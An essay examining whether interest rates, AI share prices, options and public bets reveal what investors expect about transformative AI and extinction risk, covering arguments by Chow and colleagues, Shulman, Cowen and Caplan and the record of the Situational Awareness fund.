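Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that anyone who thinks markets underestimate AI should consider betting on higher real rates. They used a fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds with a duration of 20 years, which means that its price falls by about 20% when rates rise by one percentage point. If rates rose by three points, Chow and colleagues estimated, the fund would lose about 60%, and someone with a short position in it would gain as much. (The true figure would be smaller, because a bond's price falls more slowly as its yield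 climbs.)

A 60% gain is a return of 60% a year if the correction takes one year, and about 3.2% a year if it takes fifteen. If yields move by 0.06 points on a typical day, they move by about one point in a typical year, so the bet would gain or lose around 19% a year by chance. The last column of the table assumes that the correction happens at a steady pace.

| Years until the price is right | Gain per year | Chance that a correct bet shows a loss after one year |
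|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | under 1% |
| 3 | 17% | 19% |
| 5 | 9.9% | 30% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 40% |
| 15 | 3.2% | 43% |

A manager who correctly bets on a price correction that takes fifteen years looks wrong after one year almost as often as a manager who is guessing. In a milder case that Shleifer and Vishny describe, shares that are cheap relative to a company's assets beat the S&P 500 in only about 60% of single years, though much more reliably over five years. The two economists expect managers without a long record to avoid such bets.

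"The Limits of Arbitrage" (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) observes that arbitrage traders concentrate in the bond and currency markets, partly because they can calculate what one bond should cost relative to another. They can't calculate in the same way whether the general level of real rates should be 3% or 6%, since that depends on forecasts of growth and survival. Bond prices can therefore be very accurate relative to one another while the general level is wrong.

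In 2023 a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum who traded interest rates for a large hedge fund wrote that the market rarely priced events more than a year or two ahead, and that no one in the market talked about AI causing a large rise in growth. This is one trader's impression, from before most of the recent progress in AI. But if it was accurate, low rates in 2023 were weak evidence of what traders thought about AI in the 2040s.

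### Prices left to the optimists

Traders usually have to borrow a share to short it, and sometimes nobody will lend it, as Malkiel found when he tried to bet against Palm. In 1977 the economist Edward Miller worked out that pessimists can then refuse to buy the share but can't push its price down any further, so the most optimistic investors set the price.

Suppose a company has 20 shares, and 100 investors can each afford one. Their estimates of a share's value are spread evenly between $80 and $120. The 20 most optimistic investors buy, and the price settles at about $112, although the average estimate is $100. If the estimates spread out to between $50 and $150, the price rises to about $130, even though nobody has learned anything good about the company. If pessimists could sell borrowed shares freely, they would bring the price back towards $100.

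Investors disagree widely about AI companies, so Miller's argument suggests that these companies' shares may be overpriced when they are hard to borrow. Anthropic could be an example, because only 8.5% of its shares were available for trading after it listed and analysts' price targets ranged from $90 to $300. The argument doesn't explain low interest rates, since large investors can easily borrow Treasury bonds and sell them.

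Easier borrowing would also do little to bring fears of extinction into the price of AI shares. Someone who fears that Anthropic will kill everyone has no reason to short its shares unless they expect the price to fall first.

### Profits that no one could spend

A reply to Chow and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum extended this reasoning to interest rates. It assumed for the sake of argument that transformative AI will make money nearly worthless, either because everyone is dead or because everyone is extremely rich. An investor who expects this soon gains nothing by betting on it, because the bet ties up money until it is useless. The investor's best response is to spend more now.

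The reply illustrates this with a machine that pays out $100 the day after the AI arrives. Whoever owns it on the last day before the payout gets nothing of value, so nobody should pay for it that day. A buyer one day earlier should therefore expect to be unable to resell it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day back to the present. The machine is worth nothing today, even to people who know for certain that it will pay.

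A short position in bonds pays off as soon as interest rates rise, which could be years before the AI arrives. But rates will rise only if many other people come to expect the AI and save less. A trader who shorts bonds because they expect the AI is therefore betting that other savers will change their minds in time.

The believer's own spending won't noticeably raise interest rates either. World saving is at least a quarter of world output, or very roughly $30 trillion a year. A billionaire who spends an extra $1 billion a year reduces that total by one part in 30,000, and ten million people who each save $10,000 less reduce it by a third of a percent. The reply estimated that tens of millions of people would have to change their habits to affect rates, and compared rates to a poll of upper-middle-class consumers in the United States and Europe.

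A single trader is small relative to the market, but one with an ordinary insight can borrow to bet on it and use the winnings to make larger bets. Personal spending doesn't grow in this way, because one person can enjoy only so much. Philanthropists can spend far more, and Chow and colleagues suggest that those who expect AI soon should borrow to fund safety work now. Doing so makes sense even if the market never corrects the price, but philanthropic budgets are also small compared with world saving.

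Chow and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They argued that the market would have a chance to correct unless an unaligned AI killed everyone practically overnight. To refuse to bet, they thought, a trader would have to believe in such a sudden takeover and also strongly doubt that markets absorb information quickly. A commenter answered that refusing to bet didn't require so sudden a takeover. AI might be ten years away, and the world might not notice until one to three years before it arrived.

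Betting on a catastrophe makes sense only if the market corrects early enough for the bettor to spend the winnings. Suppose someone is sure that money will be useless in ten years, earns $50,000 a year and has $100,000 in savings. Assume no interest, and that σ, the preference for steady consumption, is 1. They could spend the savings evenly and live on $60,000 a year, or put all the savings into the bet, live on $50,000 a year until the market corrects, and spend $160,000 after that. The bet is better only if the correction comes at least 21 months before the end, which is within the commenter's range of one to three years.

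A small stake needs much less time, since the winnings are easy to spend. But a dollar bet becomes $1.60 if the market corrects in time and is wasted if it doesn't, so betting beats spending only if the chance of a timely correction is above 1/1.6, or 62.5%. The reply was therefore wrong if it meant that a believer can never win, but someone who expects the world to ignore AI until the last few months should spend the money.

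This reasoning weakens quickly for people who are less certain. Someone who sees a 30% chance that money will be useless in ten years still needs savings for the other 70%. Carl Shulman, a researcher who had invested in AI companies because he expected rapid progress, objected that many people who shared this view were investing and making money. Their shares rose with each step in AI progress, long before any transformation. They also thought property might keep its value afterwards, for instance because governments that wanted to build advanced AI would have reason to reward the people who paid for the chips. The reply's author agreed that savings would probably keep some value in many scenarios, and had assumed otherwise only to argue from Chow and colleagues' own premises.

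### How much money the believers have

Shulman instead argued that prices are calm because the people who expect transformative AI don't have enough money to set them. In 2023, he estimated that the investors who held this view and invested accordingly had less than $1 trillion in total. Even $1 trillion would buy only a small part of the chip, cloud and AI industries at current prices, and other investors would sell if prices rose much.

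If two groups are equally cautious about risk, the price ends up near the average of their valuations, weighted by their money. Suppose believers with $1 trillion think a group of AI shares is worth $300, and everyone else, with $29 trillion, thinks it is worth $100. The price is then about $107. Being right would slowly make the believers richer, but if their investments beat everyone else's by 20% a year, they would need more than 18 years to match everyone else's wealth. If they were right to expect transformative AI within ten years, it would arrive before then.

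Shulman's example was the betting on whether Donald Trump would overturn his defeat in the 2020 American presidential election. Shulman and other informed bettors made money by betting that he wouldn't, but for a while so many of Trump's supporters bet the other way that the odds stayed wrong. The informed bettors' winnings left them with only slightly more money to correct the next mistake.

Halperin replied that, by this reasoning, no information could ever move a market. He added that government bond markets are much larger than election betting sites, some of which cap each person's stake, so easy profits should be much harder to find in bonds. Shulman answered that the odds had also been wrong on cryptocurrency markets without caps, though he granted that large institutions found those markets awkward to use.

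Another participant in the discussion asked whether market prices added any information. Most people, including most rich and influential people, didn't expect human-level AI within thirty years, so anyone who already knew that, they argued, had no reason to change their mind on learning that prices didn't imply it either. Halperin strongly disagreed, writing that prices aren't a vote because the people who know most have the most to gain from trading. Another commenter cited lithium, whose price reaction didn't depend on most people knowing what was in the bomb. The sceptic then asked for a concrete description of how prices could reflect a forecast that most hedge fund managers, bankers and billionaires reject, since they would surely trade against it and have more money than those who believe it.

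A minority can move a price when other traders suspect that it knows something they don't. If a stranger offers an unusually high price for shares in an obscure mining company, a sensible owner wonders why and asks for more. Halperin made this point by noting that a price can change without much trading. But the arguments for short AI timelines are public, and most investors who have heard them weren't convinced. They will gladly sell to a believer because they think the believer is wrong. In that situation, saying that the market doesn't expect short timelines is nearly the same as saying that few investors believe in them, and low interest rates add little to what a survey of wealthy investors would show. They would add more if those investors had studied the question with their own money at stake, as they study company profits.

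Investors are betting more money on these forecasts now than in 2023, but nobody publishes a total. Business Standard reported that Situational Awareness had $45 billion at its peak and about $10 billion after July, mostly in private companies. Even the peak was less than 5% of Shulman's $1 trillion and about 0.1% of the value of American government debt. Investors put far more money into AI in general, but ordinary demand for computing could justify much of it.

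The forecasts of Aschenbrenner's fund show how far a committed believer can be from other investors. IBTimes UK reports that the fund expects Anthropic's revenue to reach a yearly rate of $420 billion to $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027, while analysts expect $130 billion for the whole of that year. Part of the gap is a matter of definition, because a fast-growing company's yearly rate at the end of a year is higher than its total for that year. Aschenbrenner called the company "shockingly cheap". The fund owns a stake in Anthropic and would benefit if others agreed, but if its forecasts are sincere, investors like Aschenbrenner clearly aren't setting the price. These believers mostly buy AI shares, so their forecasts probably have even less influence on the much larger bond market, where Chow and colleagues looked for signs of such forecasts.

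### Which version of efficiency survives

Most of these obstacles are compatible with Thaler's "No Free Lunch" claim that investors can't easily make money from wrong prices. A trade that earns 3.2% a year and loses money in 43% of first years isn't easy money, and neither is one that lenders can end at the worst moment. But both obstacles allow prices to be badly wrong for years, which contradicts the claim that "The Price Is Right".

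In Miller's case, outsiders can't profit from an overpriced share that they can't borrow, but anyone who already owns it can sell. If many owners are well informed and don't sell, either they disagree with the pessimists or something prevents them from selling. For example, restrictions prevented most of Anthropic's shareholders from selling until at least mid-December.

The relative prices of most assets can be right whatever the risk of extinction, but the interest rate will be wrong if most savers underestimate that risk. Someone who believes the risk is higher can't make money from this error in the usual sense, but can be better off by borrowing and spending. So there may still be a free lunch for anyone who is right about the risk and can find a lender.

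Shulman's explanation is the hardest to reconcile with either claim. If careful students of AI could reliably have made money in the 2010s by buying chip companies and stakes in AI laboratories, then prices were wrong and people could profit from public information. Grossman and Stiglitz would allow them some reward for the work of understanding AI, but perhaps not one that large. However, we hear mostly from the investors who succeeded. Their gains could also be payment for the risk of large losses, like the 65% that clients who joined Situational Awareness at the end of June 2026 lost in three months.

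## Which positions would pay if the market were wrong

An investor who thinks the market is wrong about AI can profit from the error only if four conditions hold. The investor must believe something the price doesn't already reflect. The payoff must arrive while money is still useful, and someone on the other side of the trade must be able to pay it. The investor also needs the means to hold the position until it pays, which many informed traders lack.

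Some positions in the table use options. A call option is the right to buy an asset at a fixed price, and a put option is the right to sell an asset at a fixed price. The buyer can lose only the price of the option. The table and the examples that follow describe arguments and are not investment advice.

| Position | What the investor must believe | Does the money arrive in time? | Can the other side pay? | Can the investor hold on? |
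|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying AI shares | AI companies will earn more than investors expect | Yes, if prices rise before any catastrophe | Yes, while markets are open | Yes, without borrowing |
| Buying long-dated calls | Very large gains are likelier than option prices imply | Only if prices rise before the option expires | Yes, while markets are open | Yes |
| Shorting long government bonds | Interest rates will rise by more than bond prices imply | Only if other savers change their minds early enough | Yes | Only with spare cash |
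| Borrowing to spend or give | Extinction is likelier than the loan rate implies | Yes, at once | Yes, the lender pays first | Only if the repayments are affordable |
| Shorting shares or buying puts | A crash is likelier than prices imply | Only if shares crash before the end | Usually, unless the crisis closes markets | Puts yes, but the buyer must keep replacing them |
| A bet in which the doubter pays first | Extinction is likelier than the odds imply | Yes, at once | Yes, the doubter has already paid | Only if the believer can still repay |

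### Buying AI shares and call options

Buying AI shares has paid best so far. Nvidia's share price rose more than tenfold between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025. A fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by large technology companies, rose from about $266 at the end of 2022 to $725 on 12 August 2026. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 rose from $382 to $773 over the same period. The fund manager Doug Kass, who was betting against both funds that day, reported the August prices in *Some Favorable News on Cannabis Rescheduling* (Kass, 2026).

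Call options would have magnified the gain. At the end of 2022, a three-year option to buy the S&P 500 fund at $500 was worth about $25 under the standard pricing formula, assuming volatility of 20% a year. Three years later the fund cost about $682, so the option was worth $182, more than seven times its cost, while the fund itself had gained 78%. But under the same formula, the option had less than a one-in-four chance of paying anything. If the fund had gained 30% instead, the buyer would have lost the full $25.

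These gains don't show that 2022 prices were wrong. Suppose investors had correctly seen a 5% chance that a chip company's value would multiply by twelve within three years, and a 95% chance that it would fall by 23%. The average return would then be about 10% a year, which is normal for a risky share. One such company in twenty would make its owners rich, and they would probably think they had seen something other investors missed.

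The success is still some evidence that the believers were right. If they had put the chance of this outcome at 20% and the market had put it at 5%, it was four times as likely on their view. Someone who had favored the market's view over theirs at odds of ten to one should now lower those odds to five to two. Twenty AI companies whose shares all rose add little further evidence, because one boom raised all of them.

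A profit on AI shares also doesn't test the belief that AI is dangerous. Matthew Yglesias, a journalist who has followed some of this advice, explains why in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (Yglesias, 2026). People who worry about AI safety claim that AI will become transformative and that this might kill everyone. The first claim matters most for investment, and optimists share it. On this view, the opposite of a worried investor is one who thinks AI is a bubble. Yglesias found it "a little embarrassing" for worriers that their portfolios look so much like the optimists'.

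### The record of Situational Awareness

The fund Situational Awareness is the largest public test of whether investors can profit from short AI timelines. Leopold Aschenbrenner started it in late 2024 with about $225 million, according to *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* (2026), an article on the German investment site Aktiencheck. The article names Carl Shulman, a researcher who argued in 2023 that believers had too little money to set prices, as his partner.

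| Period | Reported return |
|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | +47% |
| All of 2025 | +193% |
| January to May 2026 | +270% |
| January to June 2026 | +439% |
| July 2026 | −67% |
| July to September 2026 | −65% |
| January to September 2026 | +88.5% |

The S&P 500 returned 6% in the first half of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Ex-OpenAI Prodigy Turns $1.5B Hedge Fund Into AI Bet*. The Straits Times' *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?* (2026) gives the figure to May 2026. Together with the half-year figure, it implies that the fund gained about 46% in June, the month before it nearly collapsed.

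By the end of September 2026, $100 invested in the fund at the start of 2025 had become about $550. Few clients will have done as well, because much of the fund's money arrived later. Someone who put in $100 at the start of 2025 and another $1,000 at the end of June 2026 would have had about $900 left of the $1,100. The fund's figures exclude the sell-off in October, according to Bloomberg's *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Wild Third Quarter, Report Says*.

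According to the Aktiencheck article, the fund held about four dollars of shares for every dollar of capital. With that much borrowing, a 17% fall in the shares wipes out about two-thirds of the capital. Many of the shares the fund sold to Citadel rose by 20% or more on the day of the sale.

Aschenbrenner had shorted software companies such as Adobe, betting that AI would hurt them, and The Decoder reports that this bet lost money too. In a November letter to investors, he blamed the borrowing, not his forecast of AI progress, and wrote that being too early is the same as being wrong. The fund has since repaid its loans and closed its short positions.

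The letter also contains a warning for investors who buy today's AI companies because they expect superintelligence. According to Sen in *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Q3*, Aschenbrenner thinks that such systems could weaken the advantages of Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Tesla and others. These investors could therefore be right about the technology and still own companies that it makes obsolete.

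So the fund's record is better evidence that Aschenbrenner foresaw demand for chips and electricity than that the market was badly wrong. Borrowing on that scale turns a good year for a sector into an extraordinary one for the fund, and the third quarter showed how much risk it added. A fair test would compare the fund with an equally indebted one that invested in the same industry without special insight, but nobody has published that comparison.

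### Shorting long-term government bonds

Chow and colleagues argued that low real interest rates left at least $1 trillion "on the table" in American government bonds alone. The estimate has four steps:

- The Treasury bonds that private investors hold have an average duration of about four years, so they lose about 4% of their value when interest rates rise by one percentage point.
- A rise of three points, which is what their model predicted from Cotra's forecast, would therefore cut the value of those bonds by about 12%.
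- Private investors held about $17 trillion of them, so the loss would be $2.04 trillion.
- Bonds with more than ten years to run account for 55% of the market's sensitivity to interest rates. If rates rose only on those, the loss would be about $1.1 trillion, which they rounded down.

Multiplying the duration by the rise in rates overstates the loss when the rise is large. The 60% loss that Chow and colleagues estimated for a fund with a duration of 20 years is too high for this reason. A single payment due in 20 years costs 72.8 cents on the dollar at a real rate of 1.6% and 40.7 cents at 4.6%, a fall of 44%. If the bonds maturing in more than ten years have an average duration of about 16 years, the same correction reduces the $1.1 trillion to roughly $0.9 trillion.

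Traders couldn't collect the whole trillion dollars, because they would have to sell short every long-term Treasury bond in private hands before its price moved. Selling on that scale would push prices down, so the later sales would earn much less than the first. The estimate also assumes that expected inflation would stay the same. If AI made goods cheaper, yields on ordinary bonds might rise by much less than real yields. The trillion dollars therefore measures how large the market's error would be, and is only distantly related to the profit available to anyone who noticed it.

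The trade has made money since January 2023, though less than its supporters hoped. The 30-year real yield rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 3.19% on 23 November 2026, which would have cut the price of a fund with a duration of 20 years by about 27%. A short seller also has to pay the interest and inflation adjustment on the borrowed bonds, which came to about 5.5% a year, while the sale proceeds earned perhaps 4.6%. On these rough figures, shorting $100 of the bonds earned about $29 over nearly four years, on top of the interest on the trader's own money. A small investor whose broker kept the interest on the sale proceeds would have made only about $10. Buying $100 of the S&P 500 fund at the same date had earned about $102 by August 2026, before dividends.

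The profit is also weak evidence about AI, because other causes explain at least part of the rise in yields. It could easily be luck, since a position like this typically gains or loses around 37% by chance over nearly four years.

Chow and colleagues mentioned funds that short bonds on an investor's behalf, including one that aims for three times the daily gain from shorting. They estimated that a three-point rise in rates would earn its owners 162%. But these funds adjust their holdings every day, which loses money when prices go up and down. If bonds fall by 10% one day and recover completely the next, the triple fund gains 30% and then loses 33%, which leaves its owners 13% poorer although bond prices haven't changed. Over several years of ordinary fluctuations, these losses can wipe out the gain from a correct forecast.

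At least one prominent believer, Paul Christiano, has made the basic trade. Chow and colleagues reported that he had written publicly about being short 30-year government bonds. Someone who is right about AI could still lose money on the trade, because if the extra demand for safe assets that PIMCO expects came before the growth, bond prices would rise first.

### Borrowing to spend or give now

Borrowing can be profitable even if the market never corrects itself. Chow and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year and expects the same income otherwise. At a real interest rate of 0%, this person can borrow $10 and expect to repay $5 on average. The average repayment reaches $10 only at a rate of 100%, when the loan costs $20 to repay.

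With a lower risk and an ordinary loan, the gain mostly disappears. If the borrower is otherwise patient, borrowing pays only when

chance of extinction before repayment > 1 − 1/(1 + r)^T

where *r* is the real interest rate on the loan and *T* is the number of years before repayment. The rates in the table are illustrative.

| Real interest rate on the loan | Chance of extinction within 4 years above which borrowing pays |
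|---|---|
| 3% | 11% |
| 9% | 29% |
| 17% | 47% |

Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction within ten years should take out a ten-year loan only if the real interest rate is below about 1.1% a year. In November 2026 the American government was paying a real rate of 2.9%, and households pay more, so this person would gain nothing by borrowing and should keep saving. The case for borrowing was much stronger in late 2021, when real rates were below zero.

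Lenders also limit how much anyone can act on a stronger belief. They lend against income or property, and they usually want repayments to begin within weeks. Debt is also dangerous if AI takes people's jobs but kills nobody, which many people worried about AI think is the most likely outcome. Someone who borrowed heavily because they expected extinction would then owe money when they needed it most.

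Chow and colleagues call their proposal to borrow for safety work "impatient philanthropy", by analogy with the economist Philip Trammell's argument that patient donors should let their money grow before they give it away. A foundation can spend its endowment faster instead of borrowing. If its trustees believe that a dollar of safety research does more good before powerful AI arrives than after, they should spend sooner regardless of market prices.

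### Tyler Cowen's challenge

Cowen thinks people who predict doom should bet on falling prices. In Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024), he listed ten excuses he had heard for not doing so, including "But I don't know when the world is going to end!" and the claim that money would be useless anyway. He proposed that they keep buying puts with a small percentage of their wealth. This would work as long as shares fell before the end, once other people recognised the danger.

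Cowen returned to the subject in August 2026 in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics*, where he suggested spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts while keeping other investments in shares. He wrote that only positions that gain when prices fall "reveal your true soul". He was unimpressed by profits on AI shares because someone who is completely wrong about AI can still earn a normal return by owning shares.

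He was answering the journalist Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees some risk that it kills everyone. Chivers thinks shorting the market would be a terrible idea if the economy booms and pointless if everyone dies. A portfolio model supports part of his reasoning. *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) describes an investor who divides money between a safe bond, AI shares and other shares. In that model, a higher chance of doom makes the investor value the future less and spend more today, but it doesn't change how the remaining savings are divided. So a high chance of doom is no reason to sell shares, unless the investor also expects them to do badly first.

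If shares return five points more than bonds in an ordinary year and lose half their value in a crisis, an investor who doesn't mind risk should stay invested unless the chance of a crisis is above about 9% every year. A mistaken short position can also lose far more than a mistaken purchase. Anyone who sold the S&P 500 fund short at $382 at the end of 2022 and bought it back at $773 in August 2026 would have lost more than the whole value of the original position.

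Puts avoid that danger, and Cowen is right that an investor can own them alongside shares, but they may cost too much. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe within a year is 10%, and one catastrophe in five begins with a market crash while contracts still pay. A one-year put then has a 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% chance of paying out, so to make money on average, it has to return more than $50 for every $1 it costs.

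| Timing of a 10% risk of catastrophe | Catastrophes with a crash first | Chance that a one-year put pays | Payoff needed for each $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All within the next year | one in five | 2% | $50 |
| All within the next year | nine in ten | 9% | $11 |
| Spread over ten years | one in five | 0.2% | $500 |
| Spread over ten years | nine in ten | 0.9% | $111 |

Suppose the index stands at 100, and a put, the right to sell it at 60 within a year, costs 0.50. If the index falls to 50, the put pays 10, or 20 times its cost. For the put to return 50 times its cost, the index has to fall to 35, a drop of 65%. The worst fall in the S&P 500 since the Second World War, between 2007 and 2009, was 57%. Even if shares became worthless, the put would return only 120 times its cost, far less than someone needs if they think the risk is spread over ten years and expect few warnings.

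These figures overstate the return that puts need. Puts also pay in ordinary crashes, and those payouts cover part of their cost. If they cover half, the required return falls from $50 to $25. A buyer who would lose their job in the crash would also need the money more than usual. With risk aversion of 3, someone whose consumption halves values a dollar eight times as much, which would cut the $50 to about $6. Cowen calls the puts a hedge, not a gamble, and he has a good case for this buyer, especially one who expects visible trouble soon. His case is weakest for someone who fears a sudden catastrophe at an unknown date.

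Replacing the puts every year is expensive if the market doesn't crash. An investor who spent $5,000 each January from 2023 to 2025 on one-year rights to sell the S&P 500 at 40% below its price, and held them until they expired, would have lost all $15,000. Cowen responds that such losses are the price of insurance.

### Whether a crash would come first

Cowen and his critics mainly disagree about how likely it is that there would be warning before a catastrophe. One critic wrote that AI systems would control all infrastructure before any humans began to worry. Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026) answers that the critic is already worried. If one person can see the danger now, others should come to see it as cyberattacks and other incidents accumulate, and their selling would lower prices. Cowen had made the same point in Marginal Revolution's *A funny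 feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024). He argued that people who expect no fall in prices before the catastrophe are predicting that twenty more years of evidence will persuade nobody, and he wondered why, in that case, they are so sure themselves.

This is a good argument against anyone who claims both that the public evidence is strong and that a catastrophe is certain to surprise people. It works less well against someone who expects the evidence to persuade people without lowering share prices. That is roughly what has happened since Cowen wrote in October 2024. Forecast timelines have shortened and the leaders of AI companies have called for slower development, while the S&P 500 has risen by about a third. The most convincing demonstrations that AI is powerful also tend to be good news for profits. If companies racing to build AI succeed commercially until they lose control of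 it, shares might keep rising until very late.

The newsletter Strange Loop Canon argues that anyone who expects the public to recognise the danger of AI eventually should be able to find a bet, such as rolling over long-dated puts, buying protection against bigger market swings, or shorting particular industries. A rich investor could even ask a bank to design a note that pays out if AI causes a collapse, though the bank would charge a lot for it. The newsletter began by doubting the worriers' excuses for not betting, but it ended up accepting that no bet is available if people won't recognise the danger even an hour before the end.

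It is easier to bet on milder disasters. The Hindustan Times column suggests buying credit-default swaps, which insure against a borrower's default, on regional banks, because smaller firms are more exposed to hacking. Someone who expects a wave of AI-enabled crime before anything worse can make this bet, and the sellers would still be around to pay. But losing the bet because the hacking never came would not count against the theory that AI might later kill everyone.

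### Bets in which the doubter pays first

The economist Bryan Caplan found a way to bet on extinction by having the person who doubts it pay at the start. In *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Caplan, 2017), Caplan gave $100 to Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface. Yudkowsky insisted on a public statement that he hoped to lose and was trying to exploit Caplan's unbroken record of winning bets.

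If a dollar is worth the same to Yudkowsky now and in 2030, the bet favours him only if the chance of an AI apocalypse is above 50%. But doubling $100 in thirteen years means earning 5.5% a year after inflation, and Caplan saw the bet mainly as one that real interest rates would stay below that. He thought even rates that high were far more likely than Yudkowsky's scenario. The 30-year real yield is 3.19%, so Caplan is still ahead by that measure.

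Nobody else accepted these terms for nine years. Then Greg Colbourn took $250 and promised to repay $500 plus inflation if the world survives to 2030, as *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports. Because the bet has less than four years to run, this amounts to a loan at more than 19% a year after inflation. Someone who expects extinction but can borrow at a lower rate elsewhere should do that instead, since no lender can collect after an extinction.

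Colbourn had already made a larger bet in 2024. An animal welfare donor gave €10,000 to the campaign group PauseAI, and Colbourn promised to pay back €20,000 plus inflation at the end of 2027 if he or his heirs were alive. He could have taken a cryptocurrency loan at about 10% a year instead, and would then owe some €8,000 less in 2027. Colbourn has said that he can't get bank loans without a steady income, but also that he wanted to show how serious he was, so most of the €8,000 is the price of publicity.

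Bets like these stay small because of the risk that the believer won't repay. One participant in *Betting on bad futures*, a forum discussion of the idea, pointed out that someone who expects the world to end will have spent all their money by then, so nobody should lend to them. Another replied that the believer could still work to pay off the debt, unless they went bankrupt. Requiring the believer to set aside the repayment in advance would solve this but defeat the purpose of the bet, because someone who must lock up $200 to receive $100 has $100 less to spend before the catastrophe they expect.

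Caplan's bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is about world output and doesn't mention extinction. Under the terms Caplan gives in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if yearly world output reaches four times its 2024 level, or falls to half of it, by the end of 2044. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. In dollar terms, Karnofsky gains on average if the combined chance of the two extremes is above one in six. But $5,000 would be worth much less to him in a world four times as rich than in one that had lost half its output. If his income follows world output, σ is 1 and ordinary growth is 3% a year, he breaks even at a chance of about 31% if only a boom is possible, but at about 5% if only a collapse is. So we can't infer from the odds alone what probability Karnofsky assigns to these extremes.

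### Donors who invest in what they fear

Some people who worry about AI buy AI shares so that they will have money if AI goes badly. Philanthropists call this mission hedging. Suppose a foundation with $100 million to spend on AI safety thinks fast and slow AI progress are equally likely.

| Investment | Value if AI advances fast | Value if AI advances slowly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI shares | $220 million | $40 million | $130 million |
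| Other assets | $130 million | $130 million | $130 million |

The average result is the same. But if a dollar of safety work does three times as much good when AI is advancing fast, the AI shares do about 35% more good. This is the only position considered here that doesn't depend on believing the market is wrong. The foundation's motive resembles that of Chen's households, who buy AI shares to insure their own incomes.

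The hedge works only if the foundation can sell the shares and hire people before it is too late. If the most dangerous systems arrive a few months after the share prices take off, most of the $220 million will be useless. A crash would also cut the budgets of many safety organisations at once, because their donors own similar assets. But it would probably come when AI progress was disappointing and the money was needed less urgently.

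The hedge also gives its owners a reason to oppose their own cause. If the foundation's campaigning brought about a pause in AI development, its endowment in this example would shrink to $40 million, but if the campaign failed, it would have $220 million. Putting the shares in a charitable fund removes the chance of personal gain, but the conflict remains because trustees want more to give away. The problem is larger for people whose stake in an AI company is also their main wealth, and some major donors to AI safety have stakes in Anthropic. Critics within the movement compare this to a climate charity that invests in oil.

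Whether the benefit outweighs the conflict of interest depends on what the donor does. Someone who funds technical research has little influence over whether governments restrict AI, so the hedge probably serves them well. An organisation that lobbies for a pause loses credibility if a pause would cost its supporters billions. It could reduce the problem by publishing its holdings, or by holding other assets that do well when AI advances, though few would track AI as closely.

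### Is refusing to bet a sign of insincerity?

Cowen suspects that worriers don't buy puts because they don't really expect things to be that bad. Caplan finds it telling that he has never met anyone who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their last years.

How much we learn from someone not owning puts depends on how many sincere believers would buy them. Suppose 5% of sincere believers buy puts, as do 1% of people who only claim to believe. If an observer starts with odds of nine to one that someone is sincere and learns that they own no puts, the odds fall to about 8.6 to one. If 80% of sincere believers would buy puts, the odds fall to less than two to one. Cowen's inference therefore works only if the trade is obviously good, and for most believers it isn't. Someone who estimates a 10% chance of extinction over a decade, roughly what Hubinger said in September, has little to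 gain from puts unless a crash is likely to come first, and loses money by borrowing at household rates.

The charge is stronger against people who think catastrophe is much more likely. Someone with good credit who says that AI will probably kill everyone within four years should want a loan at 9% and see little point in paying into a pension they can't touch until 2050. If they have changed nothing about how they save, spend or work, they probably aren't acting on the probability they state. They may be dishonest, but people also ignore risks they sincerely believe in. Many homeowners who accept that their street will flood, for example, have no flood insurance.

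Financial bets are also a narrow test of whether people believe in the danger. The Anthropic equity that Jacob Coxon gave up was probably worth more than he would have spent on puts. Others have changed careers or given away savings. Like a bet, these choices require giving something up, but they also do something about the danger.

Cowen's other claim, that market prices don't support predictions of doom, doesn't depend on whether forecasters believe what they say. Forecasters may be right or wrong about AI whether they buy puts every year or own only Nvidia.
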